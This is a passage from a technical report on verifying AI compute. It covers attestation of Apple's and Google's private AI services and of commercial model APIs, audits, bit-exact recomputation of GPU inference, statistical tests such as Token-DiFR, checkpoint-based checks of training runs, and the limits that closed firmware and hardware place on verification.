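2. Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the private key and uses it only for servers that present a valid token.
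3. Borg Prime, another internal service, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

On this account, the device learns that Google's internal systems approved the server. It doesn't compare the server's measurement with the public ledger.

The reviewers conclude that the design protects users well against malicious employees. They think outsiders could get the data only if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by making Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server. They regard Google's ability to do this as unavoidable, because a chip's designer can always build in a way to extract data.

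That argument is convincing for the chips but less so for the tokens, because issuing a false token would be much easier than hiding a leak in a chip. If devices checked the public ledger themselves, they would reject the modified server unless Google had logged the server's software in the ledger, where monitors could find it.

### What NCC Group reviewed and found

Since outsiders couldn't make this check themselves, much of the public assurance about the service came from NCC Group's review. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it in 2025, including 15 on the public report. They examined the overall architecture, the entry server's source code, an encryption library, the relay that hides users' addresses, the transparency log, crash reports, administrator access, and the rules on outgoing connections. The AMD confidential-computing platform and the phone apps were outside the scope.

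The report lists eleven findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings are ways an attacker could exhaust a program's memory, and Google said it was working on both. The third is that somebody could identify a user by comparing the times of sign-in requests and AI queries. Google replied that heavy traffic makes this difficult, while the reviewers understood that a fix was in development. The report's table marks all eleven findings as "Reported", so it doesn't confirm that any fix worked.

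The consultants' notes on the log matter most for outside verification. For example, Google's instructions identified a set of signing keys by joining three fields with spaces and hashing the result. If the fields can contain spaces, `alice bob` followed by `charlie` gives the same digest as `alice` followed by `bob charlie`. Someone could then present one set of keys as another without breaking the hash function, although the consultants expected little practical effect.

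The instructions also didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was genuine, so a statement an attacker had signed with their own key could pass. A checking tool displayed unvalidated input on the screen, so it could show a false confirmation. Google later said it had made the recommended changes to the tool.

Auditors also needed access to Google's internal systems to follow the procedure, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether someone had compromised the service's components. The open-source host stack that Google announced in June 2026 was for Apple's service, so it doesn't by itself let users of Private AI Compute make that check.

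### Attestation from commercial model providers

Businesses usually reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, surveyed the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, using the vendors' documentation as of 22 May, and found no attested inference at any of them. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs in which customers can run their own software, but didn't offer this protection through their model APIs. The survey found no documented confidential inference from Anthropic, although the company co-wrote the design paper on confidential inference that was mentioned earlier.

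The survey attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that vendors could offer attested inference within two to three years. It excludes Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that Azure OpenAI is essentially OpenAI's service with Microsoft's controls added. That is a weak reason for attestation, because Microsoft has its own confidential-computing platform, so the results don't show what Azure's customers can verify.

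On 16 September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to make the full serving stack open source so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Auditors would also need reproducible or attestable builds to verify that the running image came from that source.

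Cohere has registered its expected values with Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks whether a virtual machine matches them when it starts. This makes the values harder to change secretly than if Cohere listed them on its website. But customers have to trust Intel's result unless they can also see the history of registered values. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, though Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at start-up.

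| Service | Source public | Rebuild possible | Measurement logged | Client checks automatically | Auditor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC on Apple's chips | Partly, under a limited licence | No | Yes, in a public log | Yes, before it sends the request | Not to inspect the binaries |
| Apple PCC on Google Cloud, June 2026 | Host stack open source | Not established for the whole system | Apple promises the same transparency | Yes, devices trust only software that Apple has approved | Not to inspect the binaries, once Apple publishes them |
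| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Some components, such as the encryption library | Not by outsiders | Digests of application binaries in a public ledger | Only indirectly, through Google's internal services | Yes, with access to Google's systems |
| Cohere Model Vault, September 2026 | Planned | Depends on how Cohere builds and publishes the stack | Expected values registered with Intel | Customers can check a report, but how often is unclear | Yes, until Cohere publishes the source |

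### Audits when the code is secret

An operator may refuse to publish its serving software because competitors could copy it or attackers could study it for flaws. An auditor can still examine the source code in confidence, which is usually easier than analysing a binary. Audits can also cover things a measurement doesn't show, such as who can approve a release.

The transparency framework paper divides reviewers into three groups: first-party, third-party and community. First-party reviewers work for the code's owner, and third-party reviewers get private access to the code. Third-party reviewers may not be fully independent, since the owner often pays them, but they risk their reputation if they miss or hide a problem.

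The main limitation of an audit is that it covers only particular versions on particular dates. NCC Group reviewed one commit of the encryption library and the connection rules in force on 20 June 2025. If an operator updates its software every week and an auditor examines one release a year, 51 of the 52 releases go unexamined. The framework paper criticizes a published audit of Amazon's Nitro system for giving no technical guarantee that the audited designs matched those in use.

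Auditors also depend on what the operator lets them see. NCC Group's consultants couldn't inspect crash reports directly, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that crashes in three programs left no copy of their memory. The consultants couldn't confirm that user data never reached any other program. They looked only briefly at more than 370 connections to other services, and some documentation links were broken.

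Public inspection doesn't depend on the operator's choice of reviewer, but it works only if somebody volunteers. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious PCC flaws, a reward that a small company running vLLM can't match. Small operators may still gain from openness, because participants in the framework paper's study of more than 800 non-experts felt more comfortable sharing data with more transparent systems.

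An operator can combine both methods by having the auditor sign a certificate that contains the exact measurement of the release it examined, then publishing the certificate in the transparency log. Customers' software could refuse any release without a certificate, so an old audit could no longer be mistaken for approval of new software. Before signing, the auditor has to confirm that the source code it read produced that release, either by compiling the code or by checking an attestable build.

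## Checking the stack by recomputing results

Job records and attestation depend on hardware that the operator may own and be able to attack. Recomputation doesn't require trust in the operator's machine, because the verifier takes the recorded inputs, runs part of the job again on its own computer and compares the results. But the results can differ even when the record is accurate. If the verifier repeats a request to the vLLM service and one word of the reply changes, the cause may be a false record or a rounding error.

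### Why honest results differ

Computers store most numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after each addition. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can hold every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 256, 1 and 1 can therefore give two results:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs usually store running sums in a more precise 32-bit format, so the errors are much smaller than this, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token (a word or part of a word). If two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which an engine that always picked the highest-scoring token answered the same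 prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies.

Several things change the order of the additions:

- Hardware: the chip's design fixes how its matrix units add. An A100 GPU adds eight products to the running total at a time, and other GPUs use other patterns.
- Library version: cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, chooses among many GPU kernels that divide up the work differently, and an update can change its choice.
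- Batch size: an engine processes several requests together as a batch. A larger batch changes the shape of the matrices, so the library may choose another kernel.
- Number of GPUs: if several GPUs share one layer of the model, each computes part of every sum, and they then add the parts together.

These differences are deterministic, so a verifier who recreates the same conditions gets the same bits. Atomic additions, however, are random. Many GPU threads add their results to one memory location as soon as they finish, and the order in which they finish depends on factors such as memory delays and the chip's temperature. Even the same GPU can therefore give different results for the same job.

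Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly, with a remedy for each.

| Obstacle | How it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | The engine draws random numbers to choose each token | Record the random seeds and use them again |
| Routing that depends on the batch | A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, and may avoid a busy one | Repeat the whole batch |
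| Rounding errors | The order of additions or the precision differs | Calculate with integers, or use fully deterministic hardware and software |
| Overflow | A sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and the chip caps it | Let the number wrap around, which gives the same result in any order |
| Different rounding rules | Two systems round a division differently | Use the same rules |
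| Hardware errors | A defect or cosmic ray changes a bit | Repeat any calculation with a large mismatch |

Calculating with integers would mean converting the model. Cankaya's experiments suggest that this is usually unnecessary.

### Cankaya's experiments

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a US non-profit that studies AI risk), ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs, without any of the settings that force deterministic results. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from 16-bit floating point down to 4-bit integers, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya compared the models' scores for possible next tokens and, with Transformers, some of their internal values.

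Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU product, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. In one test, seven GPU products each processed the same prompt ten times, and each product gave the same result every time. The H100 and H200 versions also matched one another, as did two versions of the A100. But the A100 and A40 gave different results even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so a job record should name the exact product.

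The exceptions came from certain models with weights stored as integers. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results between runs, and so did one version of Qwen 3 8B when vLLM converted the integers back to floating point with a kernel that used atomic additions. With the Marlin kernel, the same version of Qwen gave identical results every time. Storing weights as integers is therefore not enough for the remedy that Baker and colleagues propose, because the arithmetic must also use integers.

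The number of requests in a batch often affected the results, but the text of the other requests never did. To protect other customers' privacy, a verifier could therefore replace their requests with filler text of the same length. This wouldn't work for a model whose routing depends on the rest of the batch.

According to Cankaya, a verifier can reproduce the numbers exactly if the operator records five things and the software uses no atomic additions:

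1. the GPU product
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the job used
3. how the operator divided the model among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating replies
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The job records described earlier cover most of this, as well as the random seed and sampling options needed to reproduce the reply itself. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per step. If the engine reads some prompts while generating replies to others, the operator must also record each request's stage and length.

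### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not have the operator's type of GPU, so Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts every bit of the GPU's results. It copies the order in which the GPU's matrix units add numbers and the point at which they cut off extra digits. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya ran every possible input through the hardware and stored the outputs. cuBLAS is closed-source, so Cankaya used one of the library's own functions to list which kernel the library uses for each matrix shape.

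Most tests used single blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 blocks. Each block has a feed-forward part, which processes tokens separately, and an attention part, which combines information from different tokens. The emulator matched the feed-forward part exactly on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the attention part, all 71 million values compared matched with a 4,000-token input. The emulator also matched the complete model on an A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. An H100 gave the same results with confidential computing on or off, so a verifier could combine recomputation with attestation.

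The emulator failed in one case, a 100-token input on an H100, where it got 37.9 percent of the values from one matrix multiplication wrong. This happened because cuBLAS used a closed-source kernel whose order of additions Cankaya hadn't worked out. The errors disappeared for inputs of 250 tokens or more.

The emulator can't yet handle most of the largest models, which use mixture-of-experts designs. Cankaya read the code of one such model and expects no new kinds of arithmetic, but hasn't extended the emulator to cover these designs. The emulator also covers only inference on NVIDIA GPUs. The results show that exact emulation is possible, but an auditor would need a much more complete tool.

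### What a match proves

A match is evidence for the declared software only if other software would have given different numbers. Moving between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 on A100s caused the shift of 1 to 5 percent mentioned earlier, but CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical values in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled. NVIDIA's release notes for the cuBLAS update between those two versions list no changes for the A100.

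Recomputation can reveal that an operator who declared CUDA 12.1 actually ran 11.8. But if the operator declares 12.9, matching results don't rule out 12.8, which could matter if the older version has a security hole. Recomputation also can't confirm the declared firmware versions, since minor firmware differences don't change the results.

Malicious changes don't have to affect the arithmetic. In the earlier example, the image that secretly copied the hospital's requests could still return the right replies. Attestation and measured images are better for finding such a change. Recomputation is more useful against an operator that serves a cheaper model, or an attacker who changes vLLM's calculations in memory after the launch measurement.

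An operator might also hide work by adding undeclared requests to a batch. Exact recomputation can reveal this because the batch size often changes the numerical results. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt processing above about 4,000 tokens, and neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave the same result during generation.

The verifier learns less if it uses a different GPU without an emulator. Cankaya compared A100 and H100 results and divided the effect of each change by the normal difference between the two GPUs. A ratio near 1 means the hardware difference hides the change.

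| What changed | Effect while reading the prompt | Effect while generating | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights in another format | 26.7 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Attention method | 10.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 | No |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not given | No |

### How many results to check

A service that answers millions of requests a day produces too many replies to recompute them all. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

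1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose one record in a thousand is false and the verifier checks 3,200. The chance that all 3,200 are true is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 4 percent, so the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching the operator. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than 3,200.

Cankaya estimates how many CPUs these checks would need for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with 6,000 tokens in each request and reply. Three modern server CPUs could do the basic arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day. Emulating the exact order of additions would probably take at least ten times as many CPUs.

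The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose. It should therefore commit to a digest of every record before the choice. The record can include the digest of one internal result from the end of the calculation, so that the operator doesn't have to store all of them.
- Each check detects every false record. A modified engine that gives the same numbers would pass.
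- The sampled records are independent. Cankaya's 3,200 records come from 50 batches of 64 requests. If the operator falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent samples, and its chance of success falls to about 5 percent.
- The operator cheats repeatedly. With one false reply among a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

The verifier could avoid the problem with whole batches by choosing each request from a different batch, but it might then have to repeat 3,200 full batches, which would take 64 times as much computation.

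### A statistical test for mixed hardware

Exact matching is difficult if the operator uses several types of GPU or doesn't record its batch sizes. Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test, Token-DiFR, that tolerates small differences.

vLLM chooses a token by adding random noise to the score of each candidate and picking the highest total. If the operator and verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

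1. It feeds the prompt and the operator's reply into its own copy of the model in one pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply again.
2. At each position, it adds the noise and finds the token with the highest total.
3. It subtracts the total for the operator's token from that highest total. The result, called the margin, is zero if both chose the same token.
4. It caps very large margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest runs.

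Suppose the verifier's highest total is 12.40, for "river". If the operator's reply contains "stream", with a total of 12.37, the margin is 0.03, which rounding could explain. If it contains "bank", with a total of 9.10, the margin is 3.30, which is much more suspicious. Over 98 percent of tokens normally match exactly, so the test needs many tokens to detect a small change.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used A100 and H200 GPUs, alone or in groups of four. For each dishonest run, the researchers changed one setting. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect detection. The values are calculated using only thresholds that would wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest samples.

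| Undeclared change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of results for earlier tokens | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract gives a value above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that figure does not account for the 1 percent limit on false alarms. The temperature change, which makes replies slightly more random, went undetected even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand were enough when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator.

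The results also depend on which runs count as honest. For this model, the Hugging Face software produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. A verifier that accepts more kinds of hardware and software must tolerate larger differences, and a dishonest operator can hide changes within those differences.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, uses compressed fingerprints of the model's activations. It detects 4-bit weights with two to four tokens, but the operator has to send the fingerprints with its replies. It also can't show that the model generated the reply, because an operator could write any text, run it through the correct model and produce valid fingerprints.

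Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's replies were close to those of the unmodified model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services differed more. Two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, formatted conversations with an older template, which probably explains much of the difference. A poor score is therefore a reason to investigate a service, but not enough to accuse it of cheating.

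Both methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use either method. To check an operator's private fine-tuned model, an auditor would need confidential access to its weights. Token-DiFR also requires the operator's sampling code and seeds. The seeds don't matter at temperature zero, because the engine adds no noise when sampling, but an operator could run the declared model for those requests and a different model for the rest.

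### Kernels whose results don't depend on the batch

Another solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which produce bitwise-identical output for a request however many others share its batch. The verifier then doesn't need to know the batch sizes, but usually still needs the same GPU product and software.

Early batch-invariant kernels were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured one for matrix multiplication that was 63 percent slower than cuBLAS. When one request in a batch needed deterministic results, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent.

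Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller slowdown in *Detent*. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the engine chooses different kernels for different batches. Their system finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them before the service starts. They tested it with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s, in vLLM and in SGLang, another inference engine. Each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long in the engines' own deterministic modes.

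These results depend on choosing fixed values that suit the expected type of work. A job can take more than four times as long with values meant for another type. The operator also has to include the values in its job records, because changing them can change the output.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference. The company replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM, its own open-source library, so a verifier can read the code that determines the order of additions. The report describes the total overhead as minimal, but its section on these kernels gives no measurements.

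| | Exact matching with standard kernels | Token-DiFR | Exact matching with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must do | Record batch sizes and the other conditions | Share seeds and sampling code | Change the kernels and record their settings |
| Hardware the verifier needs | The same GPU product or an emulator | Other GPUs are possible after calibration | The same GPU product or an emulator |
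| Result | A clear pass or fail for each request | A statistical result from hundreds or thousands of tokens | A clear pass or fail for each request |
| Slowdown for the service | Almost none | None | 4 to 17 percent with Detent |
| What can stay hidden | Changes that leave the numbers the same | Small changes within the accepted range | Changes that leave the numbers the same, including extra requests in a batch |

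Batch-invariant kernels can make verification worse if undeclared requests are the main concern. Cankaya therefore suggests that a regulator could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

### Extra sources of variation in training

Training is harder to repeat than inference because of the backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter. Its kernels often use atomic additions to combine corrections from many tokens. *FoldAttention* (2026) ran the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used library, three times for each of 73 input shapes. The standard version gave identical bits for only one shape, while the deterministic version did so for all 73 and was equally accurate.

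DeepSeek removed the atomic additions from its attention kernel. Each GPU processing unit now adds its corrections in a separate area of memory, and the kernel then combines these areas in a fixed order. In mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs used to compete for positions in one shared area. The new software sorts the tokens in advance and gives each sending GPU its own space.

Communication between GPUs can also change the results. After each step, the GPUs add up their corrections, and the communication software may use a different method depending on the amount of data, which changes the order of addition. Xin and colleagues' inference system avoids this by always adding the GPUs' values in the same order, and training software can do the same.

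Reinforcement learning combines inference and training because the model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Xin and colleagues found that when ordinary training software recalculated the probabilities of the generated tokens, only 1.0 to 47.7 percent matched the inference engine's values bit for bit. With their system, all of them matched. Generating answers took 3 percent longer, and a complete training step took up to 18 percent longer. In one experiment, the ordinary run became unstable and collapsed, while the run with matching values stayed stable. Developers therefore have reasons to make training reproducible even if no verifier asks for it.

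### Why a digest of the final weights isn't enough

The digest `c3a8…` in the operator's fine-tuning record identifies the final weights but not the script and data that produced them. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that hash verification "reveals nothing" about whether the declared procedure produced a checkpoint, because nobody can reproduce trained weights bit for bit.

That is true of most published models but not of all training. Hatta cites earlier work that reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. The weights depend on the code, data and settings, and also on the random numbers the run used, the GPU product and the exact library versions. If the operator records all of this and avoids atomic additions, a verifier can repeat the run and should get `c3a8…`. This may be affordable for a small fine-tuning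 job, but repeating a months-long run would cost about as much as the original.

### Repeating parts of a training run

A verifier can use checkpoints to check a long run in parts. It chooses two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, runs the declared script on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. This requires the full checkpoints, including the optimizer's state, not only their digests.

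Suppose the 50,000-step run described earlier has a checkpoint every 500 steps, which gives 100 intervals. Repeating five of them takes about 5 percent of the original computation. If the operator falsified ten intervals, the verifier has about a 42 percent chance of choosing at least one. If it falsified only one, the chance is 5 percent.

A dishonest operator can join parts of two separate runs and present them as one. Only the interval at the join is fake, so random checks will probably miss it. Baker and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Choi and others, recommend tests that take less compute and cover every interval. For example, the verifier can look for a sudden jump in the weights. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data used just before it, since memorization tends to be strongest for recent training data.

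Even an exact match doesn't prove that the run was genuine. Baker and colleagues describe a script that copies the desired weights from its "training data" into the model. A verifier who reran the script would get the same result every time. An operator might also choose the starting weights or the data order so that a false training history leads to the model it wants.

The verifier can make such tricks harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order. It could choose the random seed itself, after the operator has committed to the data's digest. In the operator's fine-tuning job, the starting weights come from a public model, so the operator couldn't have designed them to support a false history. Someone still has to read the script to check that it really trains the model.

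Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but say they have had only limited testing. If a repeated interval doesn't match exactly, the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. In some of the experiments they cite, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but this may not hold for every model or training method.

A random data order isn't possible for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it learns. With the same seeds and settings, the system Xin and colleagues built generated the same answers bit for bit, even with different batches. A verifier could use such a system to regenerate the answers from a checkpoint and confirm that they match the recorded training data before repeating the update to the weights.

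## What closed software, firmware and hardware leave unproved

Recomputation can't reveal firmware that leaks a hospital's requests, because vLLM's replies are still correct. A verifier can look for leaks in the source code of open layers such as vLLM and check that the installed program was built from that code, but an outsider can't do either for most closed layers.

### The closed layers of the stack

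The table describes a server with AMD or Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs that runs the job in a confidential virtual machine. A component counts as measured if a remote verifier can get its digest or version number in a signed report.

| Layer | Source public | Rebuild can match | Measured | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed GPU libraries, such as cuBLAS | No | No | Only as part of a measured image | Whoever signs the image |
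| User-space part of the GPU driver | No | No | Only as part of a measured image | Whoever signs the image |
| GPU firmware | No | No | Yes, in the GPU's report | NVIDIA |
| Firmware of NVIDIA's network cards | No | No | On recent cards, in the card's own report | NVIDIA |
| Server management controller | Usually not | Usually not | Not in the CPU's or GPU's report | Varies by server |
| Host's boot firmware | Usually not | Usually not | By a physical TPM, if the server has one | Usually the server's maker |
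| CPU microcode | No | No | AMD's report contains its version number | The processor's maker |
| SEV firmware on AMD's security processor | Yes, with little documentation | Not established | Version number, in the CPU's report | AMD |
| Intel's TDX module, which has a similar role | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the CPU's report | Intel |

A version number is weaker evidence than a digest, because it identifies one particular file only as long as nobody but the manufacturer can produce files the chip will accept.

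*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the driver's kernel module as the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system for protecting jobs on GPUs. The researchers modified that module to observe how the rest of the system behaved. They had to speculate about the workings of any component their experiments couldn't reach.

NVIDIA's network cards produce their own reports, which the verifier has to request separately. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 cards as supporting attestation, along with BlueField-3, a card with its own processors. For ConnectX-7, NVIDIA publishes a manifest with a SHA-512 digest for each of four stages of firmware. It has yet to publish the equivalent details for BlueField-3.

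The management controller, which lets staff restart and repair a server remotely, is harder to check. In some newer servers it is a plug-in module that a data centre can replace without changing the motherboard, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This simplifies security repairs, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to install a modified controller. The paper suggests that such a module might be able to read GPU memory, although NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other devices from doing so.

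### A known file with unknown behaviour

Suppose the operator's signed list contains the digest of a cuBLAS library. The verifier downloads the same release from NVIDIA, hashes the library and gets the same digest. The operator therefore declared the file that everyone else received, not one altered for this server. An attacker targeting the operator's customers through cuBLAS would have to put the malicious code in the public release, where thousands of other users might notice it.

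The digest also identifies one exact version of the library for researchers to test. They can run it, study its machine code and publish findings that apply to every server with that digest. Cankaya's emulator, for example, predicted most of the cuBLAS results it was tested on, even though cuBLAS is closed source. If somebody later discovers a flaw, the verifier can search old job records for the affected digest.

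Testing can't establish how a closed library behaves on every input. If the library changed its behaviour only when given one particular 128-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Reading the machine code could reveal the trigger sooner, but a large GPU library has a lot of it to read.

Getting the same file from several distributors doesn't mean several people have reviewed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-36347*, a page about a processor flaw, says the company has "very limited to no visibility and control" over closed files from other vendors. In most cases, Red Hat only passes them on to customers.

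### A component that no report covers

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reports that the GPU's attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of the GPU driver's kernel module. A reply explains that the GPU measures its video BIOS, its fuses and the firmware the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

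The word "driver" in the result can mislead a verifier, because a successful check of the "driver" measurements covers only small programs that the driver sends to the GPU. The virtual machine's measured image has to cover the driver itself. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a driver inside the virtual machine and none on the host.

The host's BIOS and management controller can't run inside the virtual machine. A TEE's designers try to make it secure even if these components are malicious, so the CPU's report leaves them out. The evidence therefore depends on the isolation between the virtual machine and its host. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some recent processors that could let a host administrator compromise a virtual machine's integrity. An operator that owns the server is also its host administrator, so the verifier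 must consider that the operator itself might exploit such a flaw.

### Expected values from a single company

NVIDIA alone supplies and signs the reference values for its GPUs' firmware. According to NVIDIA, the build process that produces each driver and video BIOS also generates these values. If a government forced NVIDIA to ship a modified video BIOS, the build would generate a matching reference value and the attestation would pass.

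When a system uses two verification services, each may check a different component, so neither confirms the other's result. In an arrangement that Intel describes, Intel's service checks the processor, but NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU, using what Intel calls "golden measurements" from NVIDIA.

This dependence can also hurt honest operators. NVIDIA warned that a repair feature in Hopper GPUs, the generation in the example server, permanently disables faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a properly repaired GPU can fail attestation. NVIDIA says these failures aren't a security vulnerability, and it is probably right, but an outsider who sees a mismatch has to take NVIDIA's word that a repair caused it.

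NVIDIA says that it collects internet addresses and the unique identity of GPUs to provide its attestation service. A foreign inspector who uses the service may therefore reveal to a US company which machines they are checking.

Monitors could make it harder to change the reference values secretly. According to the IETF's wiki, anyone can retrieve a list of the values NVIDIA publishes for GPU drivers, video BIOSes, network cards and switches. A monitor could download them every day and keep copies, which would reveal any value that NVIDIA replaced after publication. But the copies would not reveal that an original value belonged to a malicious file.

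### When the hardware's signature can no longer be trusted

In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw in how its processors check microcode signatures, which could leave confidential virtual machines without their protection. Later that year, researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation keys for Intel's and AMD's TEEs and used them to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

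Discoveries like these also affect evidence that verifiers already hold. For its EPYC 7003 series, AMD sent the microcode fix to server makers on 13 December 2024. A virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report, where the version of the SEV firmware has to be at least 24. Suppose a verifier has three job records from such servers:

| Date of the record | SEV firmware version | What the verifier can conclude |
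|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Below 24 | AMD hadn't released the fix yet. The operator could have defeated the protection, and the report can't show whether it did. |
| June 2025 | Below 24 | The fix existed, but the server didn't have it. The same doubt applies, and the operator has to explain the delay. |
| June 2025 | 24 | This flaw gives no reason to doubt the record. |

The signature on the November record is still valid, and the operator may have been honest, but the verifier now knows of a way to produce the same record dishonestly. Exploiting the flaw required administrator rights on the server, which any operator has on its own machines.

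An honest operator therefore needs a way to support its old claims without the hardware's signature. A verifier can still repeat parts of the job if the operator kept the full checkpoints, data and software, but not if it deleted the checkpoints because it had signed records.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a flaw in one firmware version, because whoever holds the key can sign a false report and backdate it. Outside evidence of the date limits the damage. If the operator sent the record's digest to the verifier on 14 September, nobody can have forged that record with a key stolen in October. But the verifier rarely knows when a key was stolen. The date researchers publish a method for stealing keys doesn't settle this, because a well-funded attacker may have known the method for years.

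An operator who extracts the key from one processor could also use it to sign reports for many servers that have no protection at all. The verifier can look for this by requiring reports to identify the processor that signed them. If one processor's reports cover jobs on 24 GPUs at the same time, but its server holds only eight, some of the reports must be false. A careful operator would avoid this mismatch by extracting keys from several processors.

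Manufacturers can revoke a key if they know somebody has stolen it, for example because a cloud company discovered a break-in and reported it. But an owner who secretly extracts the key from its own server won't report it, so the key stays valid.

### Minimum versions and how fixes reach a server

A rule such as "SEV firmware 24 or later" is the easiest remedy for a known flaw, since the verifier only has to compare numbers. AMD (2026) lists the values to require for many of its processors in a security bulletin from May. The verifier has to keep reading such bulletins, because newly disclosed flaws may make an existing rule too loose.

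The operator may not be able to meet a new minimum immediately. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix for the microcode flaw requires a new BIOS from the server's maker, not just an operating system update. AMD first has to send the correction to the server makers, who build and release a BIOS for each model. The operator then installs it and restarts the machine. Until then, the server can't load microcode in the new signature format, so Ubuntu's latest kernels load the last compatible version, from October 2025. An operator could therefore keep every package in its lock file up to date and still have a vulnerable processor.

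A verifier can't always tell from version numbers whether a server has a security fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) notes that an update for the 7003 series left the boot loader's version number unchanged, and points instead to a separate bit in the platform information. AMD released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 but didn't publish the bulletin until 11 August 2026, so for about eight months outside verifiers had no public reason to demand the update.

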